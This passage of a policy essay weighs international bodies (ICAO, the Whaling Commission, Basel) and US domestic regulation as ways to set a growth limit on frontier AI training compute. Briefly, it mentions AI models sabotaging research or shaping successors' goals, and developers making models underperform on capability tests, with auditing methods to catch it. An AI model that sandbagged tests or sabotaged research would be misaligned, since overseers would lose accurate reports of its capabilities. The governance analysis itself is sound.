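The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, comes closer to making rules. Under its founding text, the Chicago Convention of 1944, an elected Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect within about three months unless a majority of member states disapprove. But a state that finds a standard impracticable can keep its own practice if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

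If ICAO's procedure governed g, the Council could vote for 1.2 in June and have it in force by the autumn. The United States could then file a difference saying that its own figure was 2.

In aviation this freedom does limited damage, because international flights have to land in other countries. ICAO audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. A training run doesn't require this kind of access to other countries, so Trager and colleagues want to use trade in chips and AI products as leverage.

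ICAO has even changed the baseline of its carbon-offsetting scheme, under which airlines were to pay for growth in emissions above the average of 2019 and 2020. The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, which would have made that average far lower than anyone had planned. In June 2020 the Council switched the baseline for the scheme's first phase to 2019 alone, as the airlines had asked. An international body can therefore revise a number within months, but it is less clear that one would tighten a limit as quickly as ICAO loosened this one.

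Countries also have more reason to comply with most aviation standards than with a growth factor. An airline gains when other countries use the same radio procedures, so it has little reason to depart from them, whereas a developer gains by exceeding a compute ceiling that others obey. A closer precedent would be a body that limited something its members wanted more of.

### The Whaling Commission

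The International Whaling Commission, whose members included the governments of whaling countries, voted year after year on numerical catch limits. The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law text) gives each member government one vote and requires three-quarters of those voting to agree before a limit changes. Limits must be based on scientific findings, but the Commission must also consider the interests of the whaling industry.

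A government has ninety days to object to a new limit. If one does, the limit is suspended for everyone for another ninety days, during which other governments may also object. After that, the limit binds only the governments that have not objected. This protects a government from being held to a limit that does not bind its rivals, but it also makes further objections more likely once one has been made. If g worked this way, an objection would delay a cut by at least three months beyond the original ninety days. On the current trend, the largest training run would more than double in those six months.

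The Commission counted the Antarctic catch in blue whale units, with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, traces the unit to the whaling companies' own deals of the 1930s, when it stood for barrels of oil. The unit was a poor way to protect any particular species because the quota did not distinguish between them, and whalers kept killing blue whales, which they preferred for their size.

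In *The Plight of the Whales*, Gulland, one of four scientists whom the Commission asked to study the Antarctic stocks, describes what happened next. The quota for fin whales, the main catch after 1950, was perhaps only 10% too high. But each year's excess left fewer whales to breed, so the sustainable catch fell further below the unchanged quota. Errors in g compound too. If the right figure is 1.585 and the rate-setter chooses one 10% higher, the largest permitted run is 61% too big after five years.

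The whalers had been taking about 25,000 fin whales a season. In 1963–64 they caught 13,853, far fewer than the quota allowed, and the scientists' forecast was off by only 150. At the Commission's next meeting hardly anyone disputed the science. Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union still refused a significant cut, saying their struggling industries could not afford one. Every other member that voted was in favour, but with four votes against, the cut needed at least twelve votes to pass and did not get them.

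In 1965 the scientists advised a limit of 2,500 units to prevent further depletion, and the Commission chose 4,500. *New whaling agreements*, a note published that year in the conservation journal *Oryx*, says Japan insisted on a high figure because it wanted to recover the large sums it had spent on its fleet, and because it could not know what the Soviet Union was catching. The Soviet Union had not agreed to a scheme for international observers. When the Commission voted to protect Antarctic blue whales completely, all the countries with ocean-going whaling fleets objected, so the protection did not apply to them.

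Japan was right to be suspicious, because it emerged after the Cold War that Soviet fleets had failed to report well over 100,000 whales. Later estimates put the Antarctic blue whale population at a few hundred in the early 1970s, down from more than 200,000 before modern whaling.

The Commission also had no power to divide its total among fleets, so the whaling countries had to do that themselves. *International Whaling Commission*, a contemporary summary, records that Norway and then the Netherlands left the convention in 1959 after talks on national shares failed. In 1965 the members approved the 4,500 units but again could not agree on how to split them, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Antarctic Whaling* (1965). An agency that capped total compute would face the same dispute over how to divide it, as the naval powers did over their ratios.

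The balance of votes later changed as many countries with no whaling industry joined, and in 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected and still hunts whales. Japan objected, dropped its objection when the United States threatened its fishing rights, and left the Commission in 2019. In the meantime, it killed whales under an article that lets each government issue its own permits for scientific research. Governments could similarly use an exemption for safety research to exceed a compute allowance if each issued its own permits.

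### Inspectors first, or a vote as well

The main argument for an agency that only inspects is that governments would agree to one sooner, because they would give up much less control than if it also set g. The choice of g affects which companies lead, which data centres pay for themselves and perhaps which army has the better weapons. Even the MIRI draft, which proposes far stricter limits than any growth allowance, lets the United States and China veto the figure. Separating the two jobs may also help, since governments might trust the count more if the people counting had no stake in a particular number.

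The opposing argument is that checking compliance with an outdated limit is useless. Suppose governments choose g = 1.585 in the belief that better algorithms make each operation three times as effective every year, but the true figure is six. Effective compute then grows about 9.5-fold a year instead of the planned 4.8-fold, while inspectors correctly report that everyone is complying. Similarly, the whalers of 1963–64 stayed well within their quota while the fin whale population collapsed, and an honest observer on every ship would have found no breach of the quota.

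This shows that someone has to be able to revise the figure, but not that an agency with a vote would do so. The Whaling Commission had the vote and an excellent forecast, and it still failed, because the countries that had to catch less could block a cut or object to it. Removing the right to object would solve that problem in theory, but states could still leave or refuse to join. The United States and China would be in the same position as the whaling countries. If they could outvote everyone else, the agency would add little to what they could agree between themselves. If other members could outvote them and set g = 1, at least one of the two would probably leave.

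An intermediate design would copy the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, with seats that move as countries' capabilities change. This would make the frontier states more willing to join, but it would also give the most votes to governments whose developers want a high g.

The whaling record suggests starting with inspection. Japan wanted a higher quota partly because nobody was checking the Soviet catch, so better inspection might have made a lower quota possible. An advisory mandate would be easy to add. The four scientists did not get the quota cut they wanted, but they forced the whaling countries to stop blaming weak evidence and admit that they were protecting their industries. Someone must be responsible for acting on the advice, however. Holt reports that in 1929 the International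 Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, urged governments to take temporary measures to protect whales before the research was complete. No treaty then required anyone to act on the warning.

### What would settle the matter

Whether the agency should also set the number depends largely on how often the right figure changes, and we could find this out before any allowance exists. A scientific body could publish a recommended g every year, with its reasoning, for governments to use or ignore. If the recommendation hardly moved in three or four years, governments could probably manage the number themselves and leave the agency to inspect. If it swung from 2 to 1.2 and back, they would need an agency that could change the number between summits. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only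 route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel's second brief, in November 2026, was about how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, so recommending a growth figure would be a very different task.

It would also help to know whether the United States and China would ever obey a number they had voted against. Governments sometimes revise a technical list without writing a new treaty. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did this in 2019 when they added the Novichok nerve agents, but they acted by consensus, so no government was outvoted. A fairer test would be to let an agency decide by majority vote how large a planned training run must be before a developer has to give notice of it. Very little money or military power would depend on that threshold. If either government objected to it, or left the agency because of it, there would be no point in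 asking that government to accept a binding vote on g.

Finally, someone has to build the verification equipment and let a hostile government try to defeat it. If the estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars is right, the test would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends on chips. But if the pessimists are right, an agency could count compute only where the host government let it, and a vote to lower g would bind only the countries that were honest about their data centres.

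## The case for national regulators acting first

Counting compute is much easier for a national regulator than for an international agency, because the companies it inspects have to obey its country's laws. The regulator can demand records, fine companies and take them to court. AI Futures Project thinks that auditors working inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, would be enough to police domestic limits. If the penalties were harsh, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce some of these limits. Domestic enforcement also wouldn't require inventing a chip that resists tampering by a foreign state.

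The United States is especially well placed to act, because most frontier developers are American. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. xAI, which carried out the largest known training run, is American too, so one act of Congress could bind all four. The European Union has a working AI regulator with the power to amend its compute threshold, but it has few frontier developers and less control over what American companies train at home than over what they sell in Europe.

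A national regulator could also act without the agreement of any foreign government. AI Futures Project believes the US government could make its companies slow down today with little setup time, and points out that the government could pick the auditors without negotiating with China over them.

The weakest part of the case is that an American law normally needs the president's signature. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. However, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on AI safety. If the federal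 government does nothing, AI Futures Project thinks state governments could plausibly enforce some limits, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in California.

### Ways to slow American developers

In August 2026, AI Futures Project set out its domestic options in *How to pace the US frontier*. They restrict what a company does with its chips, or which models it may use for research. None of them is a compute growth allowance, and none limits the size of the largest training run.

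The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. A regulator could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. The companies would still earn money but would have no compute left for training. AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. It would not stop all progress, since companies could stockpile training data before the pause began and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

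After the pause, companies would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to approved purposes, for example 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company might try to evade this by having a friendly customer use some of the 70% to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

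The safety share is harder to police, because most research improves both safety and capability. AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, so a company that used it to build better models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies will hesitate to run these experiments on their best secret code, which may make the research less relevant. AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

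A regulator could instead require companies to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. With this lag, the public would probably have a new model before the company could use it to help build the next one. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research much have little reason to object, because if they are right, the lag would slow progress very little. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do.

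AI Futures Project thinks the regulator should choose either the shares or the lag. The lag would allow faster progress now than the shares would, but slower progress later, when models are more capable and, the group thinks, time is more valuable. Its ideal eventual rule would limit the risk each company may take.

Its team is less sure about when to start. They are confident that aggressive limits would be good once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive limits would be good today, but all favour trying moderate ones immediately, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

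### Adjusting a share and adjusting a growth factor

AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier models' capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly. It suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and adding some private tests so that companies cannot practise for them. Auditors would also need to see results for unreleased models.

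If the score is rising faster than the government wants, the regulator could raise the minimum share of compute for outside customers from 70% to 72.5%. This would cut the share left for capability research from 5% to 2.5% as soon as the change took effect.

Changes to a growth factor, g, take effect much more slowly. Lowering g doesn't affect models that developers have already trained, and it normally leaves this year's ceiling unchanged. If a regulator raised g from 1.585 to 2, the ceiling would take three years to reach double what it would otherwise have been, whereas raising the research share from 5% to 10% doubles research compute at once.

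A cap set as a share of a company's total computing power needs more attention from the regulator than a growth allowance does. If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year, the regulator has to cut a 5% share to 2% to keep research compute level. A growth allowance rises at a rate fixed in advance, however many chips the company buys, so developers would know next year's ceiling when they planned their data centres.

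It is also harder to turn a capability measurement into a value of g. To keep effective compute growing 4.8-fold a year, a regulator would need to set g at about 1.6 if algorithms improve threefold a year, but at about 0.8 if they improve sixfold. At 0.8, the ceiling would soon fall below the size of models that already exist, so it could hardly be called a growth allowance. A research share can fall smoothly to zero, where it becomes the pause.

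Developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on any test that could tighten their limits. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, or by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of cheating. These methods may work, but no regulator has tried them when a company's permission to grow depended on the score. A fixed g avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on capability, though that is also its main defect.

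Compute limits of either kind apply equally to every frontier company, so a government would find it hard to use them against a company it disliked. AI Futures Project adds that corruption would be easier to catch than under a system that relied on assessors' judgement, because a company either kept within its limit or did not.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

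| Proposal | Who decides | What the government could restrict | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | CAISI on growth; Commerce Secretary on blocking releases and on emergencies | Release, growth in capabilities, and inputs to development | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Release of advanced models without approval | Independent organizations |
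| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New Commerce regulator | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Training compute is an input, so the clause looks broad enough to permit a compute growth allowance, but CAISI would have to decide to create one and then set the baseline and growth factor.

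It is unclear whether CAISI would choose the numbers. The draft, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, would let CAISI require companies to "specify" the bounds as well as keep to them. If companies proposed their own figures, CAISI would be approving growth rates rather than setting them, and its power would depend on how readily it could reject a figure. The sponsors should settle this before they introduce the bill, because it determines who sets the rates.

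The draft also brings in the most urgent powers first. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. Most other measures, presumably including the growth bounds, would not take effect until eighteen months after Congress passed the bill.

The sponsors, only one of whom is a Republican (Celeste Maloy of Utah), released the draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise due process, civil penalties and emergency powers limited to serious and immediate dangers. A growth allowance would also need a date by which CAISI would have to review a bound and a default figure in case it failed to set one, but they mention neither.

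US administrative law would require some procedure by default. An agency making a binding rule ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision, and a company can ask a federal court to strike down an arbitrary rule. A company that objected to g = 1.585 could therefore demand that CAISI explain why it had not chosen 2. How much of that choice Congress may delegate to an agency is a separate legal question.

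Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This would give the regulator strong control over which models reach the public, but it would not limit how much compute developers use to train them.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have replaced a patchwork of state rules with national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with more requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues, who give no start date for FRONTIER or MONITOR, call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three. It would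 be the hardest to adapt to a growth allowance, because a growth factor is a binding federal standard.

Senate leaders were also negotiating their own bill in September. Stan reports that it would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge a block in federal court. Unlike the other three, it would override state AI laws. Without that override, a state could choose a lower g than the federal government's, and a developer subject to both would have to obey the lower one.

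### Amodei's waiting period and who would set it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also asks for legislation (Amodei 2026). He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants a law based on five principles. The first three are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company). Under the second principle, the government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Amodei wants a law because a single company could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well.

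The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Congress would presumably write this starting period into the law. A "qualified agency" could then lengthen it substantially, but Amodei does not mention any power to shorten it.

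Congress could design a growth allowance in the same way, by fixing the highest permitted g and letting an agency lower it. Developers could not then lobby the agency for a figure above Congress's maximum. But if Congress set the maximum too low, only another act of Congress could raise it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a different division of labour. A legislative body would set the waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The auditor could not change the general rule, but in an emergency it could release one version early to deal with a specific incident. The legislative or standards body would then have to confirm or revoke that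 decision.

Amodei's fifth principle comes closer to the subject of growth, but it concerns capability rather than compute. Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting a law to moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". As Parekh describes the method, the government would use capability thresholds, blocking the training or deployment of models that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security. The principle includes no yearly figure, so the essay doesn't support a particular g.

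A waiting period would also delay AI progress less than it may seem to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) on AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that either is right because both use the same group's modelling. Gould and Bostock also note that Amodei had earlier hoped pacing would provide "an extra year or two".

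BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock find that a wait of this length would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland modelled this postponement and found a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, but thinks the true effect is slightly larger. These steps make Amodei's proposals more credible. In October, however, Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill the company was circulating was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

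### Whether a domestic limit would hand the lead to China

Critics of domestic limits worry that China would overtake the United States while American companies held back. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy, including through distillation (training their models on the outputs of American ones).

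AI Futures Project gives several further reasons for the United States to regulate first. China might follow, since it also has an interest in safety. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead could give China better models to steal. And the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

That last reply conflicts with Amodei's one-way discretion, under which an agency can only tighten a limit. The agency could not loosen it in response to a Chinese surge, and the country would have to wait for Congress. A rate-setter for a domestic growth allowance would need some power to raise g at short notice, even though developers would cite China whenever they wanted a higher figure. It would also need its own evidence about Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

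To answer the China objection, Amodei proposes slowing China down directly by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Export controls could matter more than the exact size of the lead. At g = 1.585, an American lead in compute of four to eight months would last about six to eleven months if Chinese training runs kept growing fivefold a year, but about 14 to 28 months if a shortage of chips held their growth to 2.5-fold. But the controls have serious gaps. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through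 the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about it.

The estimate of the lead is reasonable but rough. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, which overlaps with AI Futures Project's range. The lead in released models may also understate the lead in unreleased ones, and Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse.

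We should trust the one-year catch-up estimate less. AI Futures Project published it without showing how it reached the figure, in a post that took most of a week to write and that it called tentative. MIRI's researchers, who also favour slowing AI down, put the catch-up time at around six months. The gap between six months and a year is large for a regulator whose limits might last only that long, and it probably depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

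Even on the longer estimate, a domestic limit would not be a lasting solution. AI Futures Project thinks that domestic pacing alone can gain at most a year or so, and Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. A national regulator could use its year to build an inspectorate, learn what happens when g changes, and check the catch-up estimate. If Chinese models began to improve more slowly a few months after American companies slowed down, the one-year figure would look more plausible, and the regulator could leave g where it was.

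## The case for a network of national regulators on the Basel model

A national regulator that slows its own developers has to worry about foreign developers, but it can coordinate with other countries' regulators without waiting for a treaty. They could agree on a maximum growth factor, which each would then enact at home. Each regulator would still set the rate for its own country, within the agreed limits.

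Bank regulators have worked this way for decades through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Committee in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with losses.

### How the Committee works

The Committee's best-known rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The requirement is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Banks usually want lower requirements, just as developers would usually want a higher g, and governments worry that strict rules will send business to foreign rivals.

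Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, central banks and bank supervisors make decisions by consensus, usually at three meetings a year. The decisions have no legal force, but members promise to enact them at home by an agreed date. The standards are minimums, so any member may be stricter. The Committee must consult the public before it adopts a standard, normally for 90 days.

Members also review each other's rules and publish the results. In December 2025 the Committee rated Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). A poor grade carries no penalty, but regulators care what their foreign counterparts think. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) wants the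 United States to adopt the latest standards partly so that foreign regulators will consider the rules for American banks strong enough.

The United States and China both belong to the Basel Committee, which expects to publish reviews of their rules in 2027. Both governments therefore already let foreign officials grade their financial regulation, though they have not agreed on any limit to AI training. This is encouraging, but Basel reviewers compare domestic rules with an international text, whereas checking compliance with a compute allowance could require access to military data centres.

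### A number that each country sets

The countercyclical capital buffer is the Basel rule most like a nationally chosen growth factor. When lending in a country has grown dangerously fast, the national regulator makes banks hold capital above the ordinary minimum. The regulator removes this extra requirement when the boom ends so that banks can absorb their losses and keep lending.

Regulators start from a common guide, which the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains in three steps. The regulator first divides total credit to households and businesses by GDP. It then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio, which leaves the credit-to-GDP gap. Finally, it converts the gap into a buffer. The guide is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets if the gap is 10 points or more.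 Between those points it rises in a straight line, which the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* writes as:

buffer guide = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%.

The Committee tested several warning signs against past banking crises and chose the credit gap, because credit tended to rise well above its trend before the worst crises. Banks' losses were a poor predictor because they are low in both mild and dangerous booms. A rate-setter for AI should therefore be cautious if developers cite a year without accidents as a reason to raise g.

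The guide can mislead too. The gap may widen just because GDP has fallen, which is a bad reason to demand more capital, so the Bundesbank keeps the previous quarter's figure while GDP is lower than a year before. The Committee expects regulators to use their judgement and explain their decisions, and they have used it freely. Of the euro area countries that announced buffer increases in 2018, only France and Slovakia had gaps above 2 points, and the guide was zero in the others (ECB 2019).

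Regulators announce increases in the countercyclical capital buffer up to twelve months in advance, to give banks time to find the capital, but reductions take effect immediately. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the Bank of England cut the British buffer from 1% to zero on the day it announced the decision.

The buffer also needs a rule for foreign banks. Suppose Sweden sets a buffer of 2%. If it applied only to Swedish banks, a Danish bank could lend in Sweden more cheaply and take their customers. Denmark's regulator therefore makes Danish banks apply the 2% to their Swedish loans, a principle called reciprocity. It may demand more than Sweden does but not less. Other countries have to match a buffer only up to 2.5%, so if Sweden chose 3%, Denmark could ignore the last half a percentage point.

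A bank that lends in several countries averages those countries' buffers, weighted by its lending in each. If 60% of its lending were in a country with a 1.25% buffer and the rest in a country with a zero buffer, its own buffer would be 0.75%.

### The same design applied to compute

Suppose the United States, Britain and Canada form a network. They agree on a baseline of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a common maximum of g = 1.6, and each may choose a lower figure. The common maximum plays the part of the minimum capital requirement, and a national cut plays the part of the buffer. Britain chooses 1.3 and the others stay at 1.6. If the network copied the banks' reciprocity rule, the ceilings after one year would be:

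| Developer's home | Where it trains | Ceiling (FLOP) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 8.0 × 10^26 | Common maximum |
| United States | Britain | 6.5 × 10^26 | The American regulator applies Britain's figure |
| Britain | Canada | 8.0 × 10^26, or 6.5 × 10^26 if Britain insists | Canada's figure applies, but Britain may be stricter with its own developers |
| Britain | A country outside the network | 6.5 × 10^26 | Britain may choose the figure and uses its domestic one |

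The common maximum carries over well, as does the rule that members may deviate from it only by setting a stricter limit. The treatment of outside countries is also useful, because a British developer could not escape the limit by training in a country without one.

Reciprocity works badly for AI training. A mortgage on a house in Stockholm is a Swedish loan whichever bank makes it, so a bank can avoid Sweden's buffer only by giving up its Swedish customers. A training run isn't tied to the customers' country, so an American developer can train at home under the higher ceiling and then sell the model in Britain. If it did train in Britain, British inspectors could enforce the 1.3 ceiling at the data centre without American help.

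A compute network would do better to reverse the rule, so that the figure set by a developer's home country also applied to its training runs abroad. Canada would then refuse to host a British run above 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But a developer could still move its headquarters, and Britain would be restricting its own companies while its people remained exposed to models trained elsewhere at 1.6. Most countries would have little reason to set a figure below the maximum, though the United States would have more, since a lower American figure would bind most frontier developers wherever they trained.

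The network should also drop the weighted average. If a developer did a tenth of a run in Britain and the rest in Canada, averaging would give it a ceiling of 7.85 × 10^26 FLOP. Averaging makes sense for a bank because its loans in each country can go bad separately, but both parts of a training run go into the same model. The lower of the two countries' ceilings should apply to the whole run.

A network would need to reverse Basel's timing as well. Banks get notice of a tighter rule because they need time to raise capital, but a developer can obey a lower ceiling by training a smaller model. Urgent news about AI is also more likely to justify tightening than loosening. A network could therefore let regulators cut g immediately and require notice before they raised it. Developers who had already bought chips for a larger run would object, with some justification.

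It is less clear what could replace the credit gap. A network could publish a guide of 1.6 for years when algorithms improve threefold or less, falling in a straight line to 1.0 if they improve sixfold, so a 4.5-fold improvement would give 1.3. But the Committee could test its thresholds against credit data from about two dozen countries and many banking crises, and nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters.

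A guide like this would also produce the same figure for every country. Bank buffers differ because Sweden may have a housing boom when Canada does not, but a better training method soon spreads across borders. If Britain and Canada chose different growth factors, it would mostly be because they were willing to accept different amounts of risk from the same models. This is a weaker reason for national figures than bank regulators have, which suggests that the common maximum would matter much more than the national cuts.

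### From the 1988 Accord to Basel III

The Committee's first big success was the 1988 Basel Accord, which set a minimum capital level for international banks of 8% of their risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. Regulators from twelve countries wrote it, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it in some form, though most had no say in it. Non-members still widely adopt the Committee's standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*.

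The Accord came about through pressure as well as persuasion. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard, and other countries could expect them to apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Large banks needed to operate in both cities, so Japan and the rest of Europe had a strong reason to settle. A compute network would need similar leverage, such as Belfield's proposed threat to withhold chips.

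Under the 1988 rules, a loan to a strong company required as much capital as a loan to a weak one. The second accord, Basel II, came in 2004 and let large banks use their own models, if their regulator approved, to estimate each borrower's chance of default. They could then set aside less capital for safer borrowers. The aim was reasonable, but the banks making the estimates gained from low ones.

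In June 2007 the British regulator let the mortgage lender Northern Rock use its own models to calculate its capital requirement. The requirement fell so much that the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September, less than three months after the regulator's decision, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The models were not solely to blame. Northern Rock's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow, and the big American commercial banks had not yet switched to Basel II when the crisis began.

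In 2013 the Committee asked how different banks' models would treat the same hypothetical assets. It found that some banks would report capital ratios as much as 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

Basel III, the accord that followed the crisis, includes an output floor, which stops a bank from using its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard calculation would give. A network of compute regulators could similarly calculate a minimum compute count from the number of chips a developer used and how long they ran.

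Members of the Basel Committee agreed on the last parts of Basel III between December 2017 and January 2019. The Committee moved the deadline for adopting the rules from January 2022 to January 2023 because of Covid-19, but many members still missed it. According to the Committee, the new credit-risk rules and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, but the new market-risk rules, which cover losses from trading, were in effect in fewer than 40%. By March 2026, about 75% of members had implemented the final reforms or would do so shortly, according to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

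The United States still had no final rule at the start of December 2026, though the Federal Reserve expected to vote on one by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Barr voted against the proposal in March and counted more than 20 material ways in which it was weaker than the international standard. The proposal drops the output floor, and for market risk it uses the standard calculation as a cap on the capital banks need, whereas Basel III uses it as a floor. Barr fears that other countries will copy this and start a "race to the bottom".

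In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, calls the departures modest. Bowman says that the most significant one, abolishing banks' own models for credit risk, makes the American rules stricter, and would question American membership of a committee that demanded "blind adherence". A country may have good reasons for a particular departure, but small departures add up. Barr calculates that the proposals, together with changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, would cut the largest banks' main capital requirement by 4.8%. With a compute growth allowance, it would be much easier to see that a country had chosen 1.8 instead of 1.6 than it is to add up twenty changes to a capital rule, although countries could still hide a departure in how they counted compute.

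The American delay has led other jurisdictions to delay too. Britain postponed its rules from January 2026 to January 2027 to see what the United States would do, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. KPMG's *Basel 3.1* records that the part covering banks' own market-risk models will not apply until January 2028. The European Union had everything except the market-risk rules in force by January 2025. It postponed those for two years, and in June 2026 it adopted a measure that offsets, for three more years, their effect on the capital of the banks they would hurt. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* gives delays by other major jurisdictions as the reason.

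Compute regulators would also be tempted to wait for each other, and with the compute used in training runs growing fivefold a year, a delay as long as Britain's would do more harm than in banking.

A network might avoid some of this by following the buffer's example. The Bank of England could cut its buffer in a day because British law already contained the framework and let the Bank choose the figure. Its independence from ministers probably helped too. Members of a compute network should likewise enact the baseline, the counting rules and the range for g once, so that a regulator could lower g without going back to its legislature.

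### When regulators can rely on each other

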